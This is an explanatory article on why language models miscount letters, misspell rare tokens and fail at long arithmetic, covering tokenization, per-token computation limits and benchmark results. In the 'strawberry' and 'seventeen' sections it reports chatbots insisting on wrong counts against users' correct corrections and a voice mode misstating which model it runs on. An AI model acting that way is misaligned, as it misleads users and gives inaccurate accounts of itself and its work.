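# How language models misjudge their limits in spelling, counting and arithmetic

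## How tokens and fixed computation limit a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text, which developers train on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models with further training in answering questions. Some tasks that a schoolchild can do with pencil and paper, such as counting the letters in a word or multiplying two long numbers, have been harder for these models than writing an essay or a working program. Models have also tended to attempt such tasks with full confidence and to describe methods they did not use.

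Language models have trouble with spelling, counting and arithmetic in large part because they handle text in chunks called tokens, which usually span several letters, and do a fixed amount of computation for each token they write. Neither feature makes the tasks impossible, and researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty each one explains.

### From text to tokens

Before any text reaches the model, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a few digits or a single character. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives about four characters per token as a rule of thumb for English. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, receives the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" as eight numbers (the mark ␣ stands for a space that belongs to the token):

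| How | ␣many | ␣R | 's | ␣are | ␣in | ␣strawberry | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5299 | 1991 | 460 | 885 | 553 | 306 | 101830 | 30 |

The number 101830 identifies a row in a table. The row holds a long list of values, called an embedding, which training has adjusted so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The number doesn't encode the fact that the word has ten letters, three of them r's. A model can still pick up spelling indirectly, because its training text contains misspellings, capitalised versions and words that somebody has spelled out. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) call this "token awareness" in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They point out that training rewards the prediction of whole tokens, so a model learns how many r's a token contains only where the text lets it infer the number.

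The same word can also be split into different tokens. *GPT-5.2 still counts two r’s in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's tokenizer tool splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry" when there is no leading space. The older GPT-4 tokenizer produces "str", "aw" and "berry", with the token numbers 496, 675 and 15717, according to the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024). Words commonly have different tokens with and without a leading space. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "February", which has one number with the space and another without. A model has to learn from its training text that these versions are the same word, and what it has learned about the spelling of one may not carry over to the other.

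### How a vocabulary comes about

The cuts look arbitrary because they come from counting which symbols most often occur together, without regard to syllables or meaning. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to help translation programs handle words outside their vocabulary. It starts from single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, and repeats.

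Sennrich and colleagues include a toy word list in their code: "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. With a dot for the end of a word, the first five merges are these:

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

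If the procedure stops here, "lowest", which is not on the list, becomes two tokens, "low" and "est·", while "newest", which is on the list six times, still takes four. Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives 50,000 to 200,000 as the typical range for vocabulary size.

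GPT-2's tokenizer first splits text into words, numbers and punctuation, and it merges only within those pieces. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains that a space goes with the word that follows it. Words in running text therefore appear most often with a space attached, which is why " strawberry" includes one.

Developers accept the drawbacks of tokens because processing text as single characters takes much more computation. A text is several times longer in characters than in tokens, and the computation a model needs rises with the length of what it processes. Some experimental models read raw bytes, but most models in wide use work on tokens.

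### How numbers break up

Plain byte-pair encoding splits numbers inconsistently. In GPT-3's vocabulary, some three-digit numbers have their own token and others don't, so two numbers of the same length can be split in different places. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the two fixes that developers adopted. Google's PaLM and the first two generations of Meta's Llama give every digit its own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and split longer numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left.

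Both schemes remain in use. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models up to version 2.5 as using single-digit tokens, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as using multi-digit tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) inferred from token counts in September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 also group digits in threes from the left, so a forty-digit number becomes thirteen groups of three and one leftover digit.

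Cutting from the left is awkward for arithmetic, where place value runs from the right. Singh and Strouse give the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Cut from the left, it looks like this:

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

The last token of each number being added is its units digit, while the last token of the answer covers tens and units together. None of the answer's tokens lines up with the tokens above it. Writing the numbers with commas forces the cuts to fall from the right:

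8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, the commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well. Extra spaces, which lengthened the text without changing where the numbers were split into tokens, did not help. When the answer was longer than either number being added, GPT-3.5's accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, it got the first three digits right but got the fourth wrong, which is the first digit of the second token. A model that guessed from similar sums would be unlikely to fail so consistently, and Singh and Strouse interpret the pattern as a sign that the model follows a systematic but faulty procedure.

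### One forward pass

A language model produces text one token at a time, making one forward pass for each new token. In a forward pass, the embeddings of all the tokens so far go through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the values at every position, using information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

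The number of layers in a model does not change with the question. A model with 80 layers has 80 rounds of computation for the next token, whether the question is the capital of France or the product of two twelve-digit numbers. A longer input requires more computation, but the extra computation happens in parallel within each layer and adds no rounds. The fixed number of rounds matters when each step needs the result of the step before, as in carrying digits from column to column or keeping a running count.

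Token size determines how much of a sum a model must compute in one pass. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must write 578 as one token, so it has to compute the whole sum in a single pass. A model with single-digit tokens needs only the 5 at first and can compute the 7 and the 8 in later passes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) draws this contrast and adds that single-digit models seem to also compute the digit after the one they are about to write, to check for a carry.

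A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each result it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, which can use from its first layer a result that the previous pass needed all its layers to compute. To count the a's in "aababaa", for example, a model can write the running total after each letter (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5), so each pass only has to add one or zero to the previous total. Intermediate steps written before an answer are called a chain of thought.

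*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes the argument mathematically for the transformer, the layered design that nearly all language models share. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. This class excludes even the problem of telling whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd or even number of ones. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided its embeddings grow slowly with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can solve, while a number proportional to the length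 itself adds a good deal. For an input of a thousand tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand.

These results describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, and "can solve" means that suitable settings of the model exist, though training may not find them. The results also do not explain a miscount in a ten-letter word. Zhang and colleagues note that models of GPT-4's size have enough layers to count to ten internally, and they attribute such errors largely to the tokenizer.

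Their experiment shows how the two limits combine. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. In one version the letters ran together, so that the tokenizer merged two to four of them at a time. In the other, quotation marks and commas kept each letter in a token of its own. The figures are percentages of correct answers over 1,000 strings:

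| Letters in string | Merged, at once | Merged, with steps | Separate, at once | Separate, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For strings longer than twenty letters, separating the letters barely helped a model that answered at once, and writing out steps reduced accuracy when the letters were still merged into tokens. Accuracy improved greatly only when the letters were separated and the model wrote out its steps. This may explain an apparent conflict with Xu and Ma (2024), who gave models real words with one character per token in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, found no improvement in counting, and rejected tokenization as the cause. They did not prompt their models to reason step by step, and Zhang and colleagues also found the smallest benefit without such reasoning. Tokenization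 is probably part of the cause, but removing it still leaves the limit of fixed computation.

### Three questions about a failure

When a model gets a long addition wrong, the error alone doesn't settle three easily confused questions: whether the model can do the task, whether it has the information the task needs, and whether it can predict if it will succeed.

Whether a model can do a task depends on how it produces its answer. Xu and Ma asked GPT-4o how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words. It was right 82.4% of the time when asked directly, and with step-by-step reasoning it solved all of their counting tasks. Models specialised in programming counted poorly when they answered in words but wrote perfect Python code for the same tasks. In arithmetic, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on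 nine numerical tasks and found that they rely heavily on long written reasoning to calculate. A model that cannot count letters when it answers immediately may therefore succeed when it writes out steps or makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a calculator.

A model can hold information that its answer does not reflect. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 examples that repeat the problem with commas in the numbers before answering it. The model then did nearly as well as when it received the commas from the start, so the digits and their places had been available to it all along. Researchers can also look for information inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the model's internal values. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used probing classifiers on the layers of several models to predict the first, second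 or later letter of a token, and found that accuracy rises abruptly at a certain depth. A successful probe shows that the internal values contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

The last question concerns self-assessment, a model's statement or estimate of whether it can do a task, normally made before the attempt. There are two quite different ways for an estimate to be good or bad, and a small invented example separates them. A model faces ten multiplications, and before each one it states the probability that it will get the answer right:

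| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability (%) | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 83 | 80 | 77 |
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model's average stated probability of being right is 90%, but it answers 40% of the questions correctly. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual one, which here is 50 percentage points.

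The ranking, however, is very good. Discrimination is how well a score separates the tasks a model will get right from those it will get wrong. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each task the model got right is paired with each task it got wrong, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the first task had the higher score, counting a tie as half. Four right answers and six wrong ones make 24 pairs. Only one is out of order, because the model failed task D, which scored 95, and succeeded at task E, which scored 94. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

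A model that estimated a 40% chance of success for every task would have the opposite profile, with no overconfidence and an AUROC of 0.5. Its average estimate would be exactly right, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to check. The overconfident model is more useful to someone who knows how its estimates relate to its results. Sending every task with an estimate below 94% to a calculator would catch five of the six failures and include none of the successes. However, a rule that had the model request help whenever it estimated that failure was more likely than success would never trigger, because its lowest estimate is 77%.

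The correct estimate also depends on the setting. If the model gets four of the ten multiplications right when it answers immediately and all ten right when it can run code, then an accurate forecast is 40% in the first case and 100% in the second. The correct answer to "Can you multiply these numbers?" therefore depends on whether the model can run code.

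## Counting letters in "strawberry" and "seventeen"

In August 2024 people began posting screenshots of chatbots saying that "strawberry" has two r's instead of three. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collects several of these exchanges. In one, a user corrected ChatGPT by counting one r in S-T-R and two more in A-W-B-E-R-R. ChatGPT replied that the user had cleverly split up the word to make it seem like three, and still answered two. The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot would accept the right number after some argument, then give the wrong one again later in the same conversation. One reader found that ChatGPT got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right.

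Most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time, according to Yank-Jacobs (2026) in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*. Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" became a standard joke at the expense of new models. GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry" in 2025, and Gülen reported later that year that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry". On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could at last answer the "strawberry" question. TechRadar (2026) reported that users then asked about "cranberry" and got wrong answers, which suggests that ChatGPT had learned the answer to a famous question rather than how to count letters.

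### The voice mode and "seventeen"

On 13 September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three, but there are four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the voice mode then offered to go through the word, spelled it correctly letter by letter, and again gave the total as three. When Husk pointed out that it had just spelled out four e's, it repeated its answer. After several rounds it said "Alright". Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, and it said no, the answer was still three.

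In the same conversation, the voice mode named GPT-6 as its underlying model and described GPT-6 as "pretty much" the smartest one available. An OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode was still running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. The employee said this model can hand a question to a more powerful one when needed, but had not done so in the video. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections would not be a reason to hand the question over, and the employee called that a good point.

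"Older" is relative here, since OpenAI had launched GPT-Live only in July 2026, as Sweezy (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. It was meant to remove the delays from spoken conversation. Three days before Husk's video, OpenAI advertised the model's ability to delegate deeper reasoning to other models and tools in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

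The video therefore contains two largely unrelated errors, a wrong count and a wrong self-description. A language model cannot directly look up its own version. It names a model based on its training text and the developer's instructions in the conversation, either of which can be out of date or misleading. The decision not to delegate is more relevant to self-assessment. If GPT-Live-1 delegates questions that look difficult, it will probably not delegate a spelling question that a young child could answer, however badly it does on such questions.

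The employee's explanation covers why a weaker model answered, but it doesn't explain why a model counted three e's just after producing four, one at a time.

### Are the tokens to blame?

Language models receive tokens rather than letters, and this is the usual explanation for why they miscount letters. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether it explains the errors, partly because they tested different versions of the claim.

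One version predicts that the way a tokenizer cuts up a word should affect whether the model counts its letters correctly. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, tested this on a large scale. They drew 175,000 strings from a collection of ordinary text, with balanced coverage of every length from four to ten characters, and turned them into four kinds of question. Two involve counting: how often a given letter occurs, and how many different characters a string contains. The other two ask for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The prompt told the models to reply with the final number and nothing else, so they could not write out any steps. These are the percentages of correct answers:

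| Model | Count a letter | Count different characters | Find first | Find last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |
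| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 |

The "strawberry" question turns out to be the easiest of the four. Uzan and Pinter then correlated correctness with properties of each string. A correlation of 0 means that a property is no guide to whether the model is right, and a correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in perfect step as the property increases. For counting a letter they found:

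| Property of the string | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True number of occurrences | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length in characters | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a property accounts for. For GPT-4o, the true count accounts for about 12% and the number of tokens for almost none, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Uzan and Pinter found almost no overlap between the models' mistakes on this task, so no set of words seems to be hard for every model.

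The correlation with the true count may also reflect guessing. Short words rarely contain the same letter three or four times, so a model that tends to guess "one" will often be right and will fail mainly on higher counts. That could be how Mistral 7B, the smallest model in the table, beat Llama 3.3 70B by ten points.

Tokens mattered more for the questions about a letter's position. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with correlations of about −0.25, the strongest of any property measured for that model. A long token apparently gives a model less information about a letter's position than about its presence.

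The weak correlation in CharBench shows that splitting a word into four tokens rather than two makes little difference to letter counting. Tokens may still make the whole task harder than it would be with single letters, but the comparison can't test this because the models received every string as tokens.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that tokenization strongly affects accuracy. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and had them give the length of a string instead of the frequency of a letter. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words that form a single token to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%.

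This result is harder to interpret than it looks because a word of six tokens is nearly always long, and the letters in long words are hard to count anyway. Accuracy was also highest on single-token words, even though the tokenizer hides their letters most completely. These are mostly common words, so a model has had many chances to learn their letter counts.

A better test in the same data compares English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers rarely have long tokens for random letters, so these strings averaged 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons across models and tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Smaller tokens therefore seem to help, since models should find random strings harder if familiarity were what mattered. In the other 172 comparisons, though, the effect was too small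 to detect.

### Forcing the letters apart

A more direct way to test the tokenization explanation is to give the model single letters and see whether it improves. Xu and Ma did this with real words and rejected the explanation. They also tried ten ways of altering the words, such as swapping, repeating or shuffling letters, but none helped all the models.

Xu and Ma also tested two other popular conjectures. One is that models have seen too little character-level text. They split film reviews and other short texts into single characters and asked the models whether the writer's opinion was favourable. Accuracy dropped only slightly, and they concluded that the models can reason about characters well enough. That conclusion seems too strong. To judge a review, a model only has to reassemble enough words to get the tone, so it can misread a few letters and still answer correctly. When it is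 counting letters, a single misreading can make the count wrong.

The remaining conjecture predicts more errors in words with many different letters. It comes from a theoretical result that links a transformer's ability to count to the size of its embeddings. Xu and Ma held word length fixed and varied the number of different letters, and found no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3. When they held the number of different letters fixed and varied word length, both models got worse as words grew beyond ten letters, which agrees with CharBench's finding on length.

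Zhang and colleagues found that separating the letters in random strings of a's and b's helped a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much as it had helped GPT-4o mini when that model wrote out the count. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, Claude counted the a's correctly 50.6% of the time when the letters ran together and 91.4% when a comma and a space separated them. Quotation marks around each letter, which had worked best for GPT-4o mini, gave 87.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the extra marks made the written count so long that Claude lost its place.

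When the letters ran together, GPT-4o mini's wrong answers on the longest strings were all too low, as though it had skipped some of the letters inside a token such as "abaa". When the letters were separate, its errors went in both directions and were mostly small. Uzan and Pinter also found that models tend to undercount letters in real strings, and the wrong answers for "strawberry" and "seventeen" were both one too low.

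Tokenization can't explain all of the counting errors. Even when every letter had its own token and the model wrote out its count, GPT-4o mini counted b's more accurately than a's (70.8% to 56.1% on the longest strings) and z's more accurately than e's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of common letters carry more meanings, which makes them harder to pick out, but they didn't test this.

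Spelling may explain the difference between the two studies. The word "strawberry" appears many times in a model's training text, including in forms that reveal its letters, so separating the letters adds little that the model could not recall. Nobody has ever spelled out most random strings of a's and b's, so separating their letters gives the model information that it would otherwise have to work out from its tokens.

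### Knowing to spell first

A model that can recall a word's spelling and count a list of letters has the abilities it needs to answer the "strawberry" question. On this argument, it fails because it uses the wrong method. A person who hears the question can't see the letters either, but will usually spell the word out and count. The model answers at once because nothing indicates that the question requires more than recalling a fact.

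GPT-3.5 Turbo, which predates the "strawberry" affair, could use the method when asked. A user told it to spell the word with one letter per line and keep a running count of the r's. It wrote the ten letters in the right order and gave the total as 3. It labelled the second and third r's correctly but put "1st R" beside the A, one line late. The example is good evidence that the model could spell the word. It is weaker evidence that the model counted in the way it displayed, because the total was right despite the wrong label.

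Xu and Ma provide broader support. They found that GPT-4o succeeded once it reasoned step by step. Some models also did considerably better when free to answer in their own words than when told to give only a number, which suggests that they sometimes started to work through the letters unprompted. Llama 3 improved from 34.6% to 70.4% on letter counting after further training on examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer. But the training did not make it more careful with letters in general, since its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 64.4% on the length of a word and from 57.8% to 35.0% on the number of different letters.

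To deal with this problem, Anthropic used to instruct Claude to number each word, letter or character before giving a count. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation in the Claude app. The prompts for Claude 4 and later models no longer include it.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 letter-counting questions, with correct answers split equally among one, two and three. Answering in a single forward pass, the models scored about the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". Yet linear probes trained on the models' internal states at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including for questions the model got wrong. The probes did worse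 at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues traced part of the failure to the last two layers, which lowered the probability of the correct number and raised that of the model's usual answer.

However, a probe that detects only word length will predict the count better than chance, because a word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times. Datta and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different words, which prevents memorization but does not remove this shortcut.

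*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports the same flaw in its own first design. In that design, the number of repeated letters in a word alone predicted the count 59% of the time, and the letter asked about alone predicted it 46% of the time. After a redesign that controlled for length, repetition and the letter asked about, the best remaining shortcut was right 40.4% of the time. When the prompt included three worked examples, probes did better than that shortcut in 14 of 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points. Many models therefore hold information about the count that simple cues can't account for, though probably less than the 80% figure suggests.

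Critics of the argument reply that recalling a spelling is not the same as seeing the letters. A reader can check each letter against the page, but a model that recalls a spelling wrongly has nothing to check it against, because it received only the token. For a rare token, the training text may never have shown the letters. Recall can also be harder during another task, so a model may be able to spell a word when asked but fail to use the spelling while counting. Both sides accept that a model works from memory, but they differ on how often that memory is good enough. It usually is for common English words, but it was not for random strings of a's and b's.

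### Letter counting in 2026

The most useful recent figures, published in September 2026, come from an appendix to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, a study of how AI agents shop online. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues used letter counting to confirm that the reasoning setting on six commercial models made a difference. They asked each model five questions 100 times with reasoning switched off and 100 times with it set to high. The models had no tools and no system prompt.

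One question was about the number of r's in "raspberry" and another about the number of w's, which is zero. The other three were about the w's in "waspbewwy", the s's in "laspbelly" and the b's in "baspbebbby", words invented so that no model could have learned the answers. Across all models and questions, accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it.

Halimeh and colleagues also recorded how often each model spelled out the word in its visible answer when reasoning was off. All figures are percentages:

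| Model | Spelled the word out, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 76.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.4 | 32.6 | 96.0 |

The models that spelled the word out unprompted were mostly the ones that got it right. Both Claude models did so without the old instruction in a system prompt, so they must have learned to do it in training. "Reasoning off" is therefore a misleading label for them, because they did the same work in the answer itself. The OpenAI models depended on hidden reasoning, which the setting had removed, and replied in one short sentence.

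With six models the pattern is only suggestive, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is an exception, since it spelled the word out far more often than GPT-5.4 but scored slightly lower. Comparing a single model with and without reasoning gives stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer for "waspbewwy" in none of its 100 attempts without reasoning and in all 100 with it. Even without reasoning, it scored at least 90 out of 100 on each of the other questions, so its average of 76.8% was low mainly because of this one word. GPT-5.4 mini was right about "raspberry" only 5 times in 100 without reasoning and every time with it.

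The extra reasoning was short, with median lengths between 65 and 284 tokens for the four models whose makers report the figure. All 20 of the remaining errors came from GPT-5.4 mini, and 19 of them were on "waspbewwy". However, five questions about short words are a narrow test, and repeating them 100 times makes their scores more precise but doesn't test any new words.

Products that answer quickly still make such mistakes. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs found that the AI summary at the top of Google's search results kept suggesting that there are p's in "Google". Users cannot easily tell whether a model worked through the letters or replied at once.

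The "seventeen" video doesn't fit the argument about spelling first, because the voice mode spelled the word out and still gave the wrong count. Halimeh and colleagues mention a similar failure, in which a model's reasoning lists the letters correctly but its final answer is wrong. This can't have been common in their data, which had only 20 errors in 3,000 attempts. The voice mode had also said "three" before it spelled anything. A model's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones, so it may have repeated that number instead of counting the letters. In the successful GPT-3.5 exchange, the letters came before any total.

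## Spelling, reversing and editing words

Spelling a word out before counting its letters helps only if the model gets the spelling right. The model must have learned that spelling from its training text.

### How a model learns the letters in a token

Some text spells a word out, as when somebody writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" in a forum post. Capitals give less direct evidence. GPT-4o's tokenizer has one token for " strawberry" but splits " STRAWBERRY" into four, and a model that can rewrite a sentence in capitals has learned to match that one token with those four. Typing errors such as "strawbery" break into different tokens again but appear in the same kinds of sentence as the correct word. A line of Python code that cuts "strawberry" at the w and gets "berry" shows which letters follow the w. A model that combines enough of this evidence could work out that "strawberry" has three r's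 without having read the number anywhere.

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) found two further sources by training small models on altered text. Their main model had 12 layers and learned from about 13 billion tokens of web pages. They then trained a classifier to judge, from a token's embedding alone, whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the test tokens did, so guessing would score 50%. Because a long token is more likely to contain any given letter, they also matched the two halves for length. The classifier was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 84.0% with embeddings from GPT-J, a much larger public model. For their own model, it scored 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on those of seven or more.

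Sato and Sasano repeated the training with two kinds of altered text, and also with whole words in place of tokens. These are the classifier's scores in percent:

| Training text | Tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each spelling swapped for a fixed random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Every letter replaced at random each time | 58.2 | 50.0 |

Swapping the spellings leaves grammar and meaning intact but removes the link between how a word is used and how it is written. English has many such links. For example, words ending in "ing" tend to be used in similar ways, as do words ending in "berry". Without these links, accuracy fell by 12.9 points.

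The text in the last row is noise, so no letter helps predict the next. The classifier could only guess with whole words, but it scored 58.2% with tokens because the tokenizer added information. The tokenizer's merges have a fixed order of priority, so two letters that merge early rarely end up on opposite sides of a token boundary. A model can learn which tokens tend to follow which, and that pattern gives clues to the letters at their edges. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokenizer they designed. When they swapped its tokens at random to erase the pattern, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 50.1%.

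To spell a token, a model must produce all its letters in order, which takes more than knowing that it contains an r. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* gave four open models of about seven billion parameters three examples of spelled-out words, then had them spell single tokens of five letters or more. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its 19,724 tokens correctly, while Amber, another of the four, spelled 58.9%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later ones. In three of the models, a classifier that read only the token's embedding could recover the first letter more than 80% of the time, but it also did worse with each later letter. The models rebuilt the later letters in their higher layers as they wrote, when they could also use the letters they had already written.

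Spelling of this kind is easier from the start than from the middle, like reciting a phone number. Reversing a word should then be much harder than spelling it, because the model has to begin with the last letter. The embedding holds little information about that letter, and the model has not yet written the letters that would lead up to it.

### "riedenheit"

In 2025, people tried this with "riedenheit", the end of the German word *Zufriedenheit* (contentment). The fragment is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, but the tokenizer uses that token only in some contexts. After a space, it produces " r", "ieden" and "heit" instead, and with a capital R it also produces three tokens.

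A user put the fragment *riedenheit* in quotation marks, which made it a single token, and asked ChatGPT to spell it. ChatGPT spelled *Zufriedenheit* instead. Without the quotation marks, it gave the right letters, presumably because the space before the fragment split it into more familiar pieces. But ChatGPT also succeeded with "Can you spell 'riedenheit' letter-by-letter?", where the fragment was probably a single token again. It could also join r-i-e-d-e-n-h-e-i-t back together. It could not reverse the fragment, and it had about as much trouble picking out every other letter.

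The model may have failed because training text contains many words spelled forwards and very few spelled backwards, so what it has learned about a rare token depends on the direction and wording of the question. This is likelier than the model taking "riedenheit" for a typing error and correcting it. Such a correction would be reasonable for a piece of a German word, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT also failed to reverse " milioane", a complete Romanian word.

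GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed "riedenheit" when a user broke the task into seven steps. The model had to make up words containing the fragment and spell them, then spell the fragment itself, number its letters, list them from ten down to one and join them. GPT-3.5 has an older tokenizer that may split the fragment into several tokens, so this success is better evidence for the method than for the model's knowledge of the fragment as a single token.

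Common words cause similar trouble when slightly altered. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports tests from 16 November 2025. By then, the leading models answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly, but Gemini got it wrong when the word had an extra r and the question included a confusing parenthesis. A model that recalls the usual spelling will answer incorrectly when the word is misspelled.

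### Why the skill arrives late

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to low mutual information, which means that a token, as the model receives it, reveals little about its characters. They used 19 synthetic tasks to isolate character-level skills and found that these skills appeared suddenly, and only late in training.

Cosma and colleagues explain the jump with models from percolation theory. Randomly linked dots form small, separate clusters until the number of links passes a certain point, after which most of the dots quickly become part of one large cluster. Similarly, a language model could collect isolated facts about the letters in its tokens for a long time before they connect into a general skill. Cosma and colleagues conclude that learning the letters of a token is not fundamentally different from learning common-sense knowledge.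 If they are right, more training should eventually produce the skill, but tokens as rare as "riedenheit" would be among the last to benefit.

They also propose a small addition to the architecture that gives the model information about characters alongside its usual tokens. The change considerably improved reasoning about characters and kept the advantages of tokens.

### Practical tasks

CharBench and similar tests ask about single letters in single strings, which few people need a chatbot for. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, built ten tasks closer to real work, such as masking the digits of a card number or reading the board in a game of five-in-a-row. They put 1,700 questions to nine models. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on some of the tasks for two models that answer directly (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4) and two that reason first (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5):

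| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a text into a log of keystrokes | 86 | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| Turn a log of keystrokes into the final text | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 |
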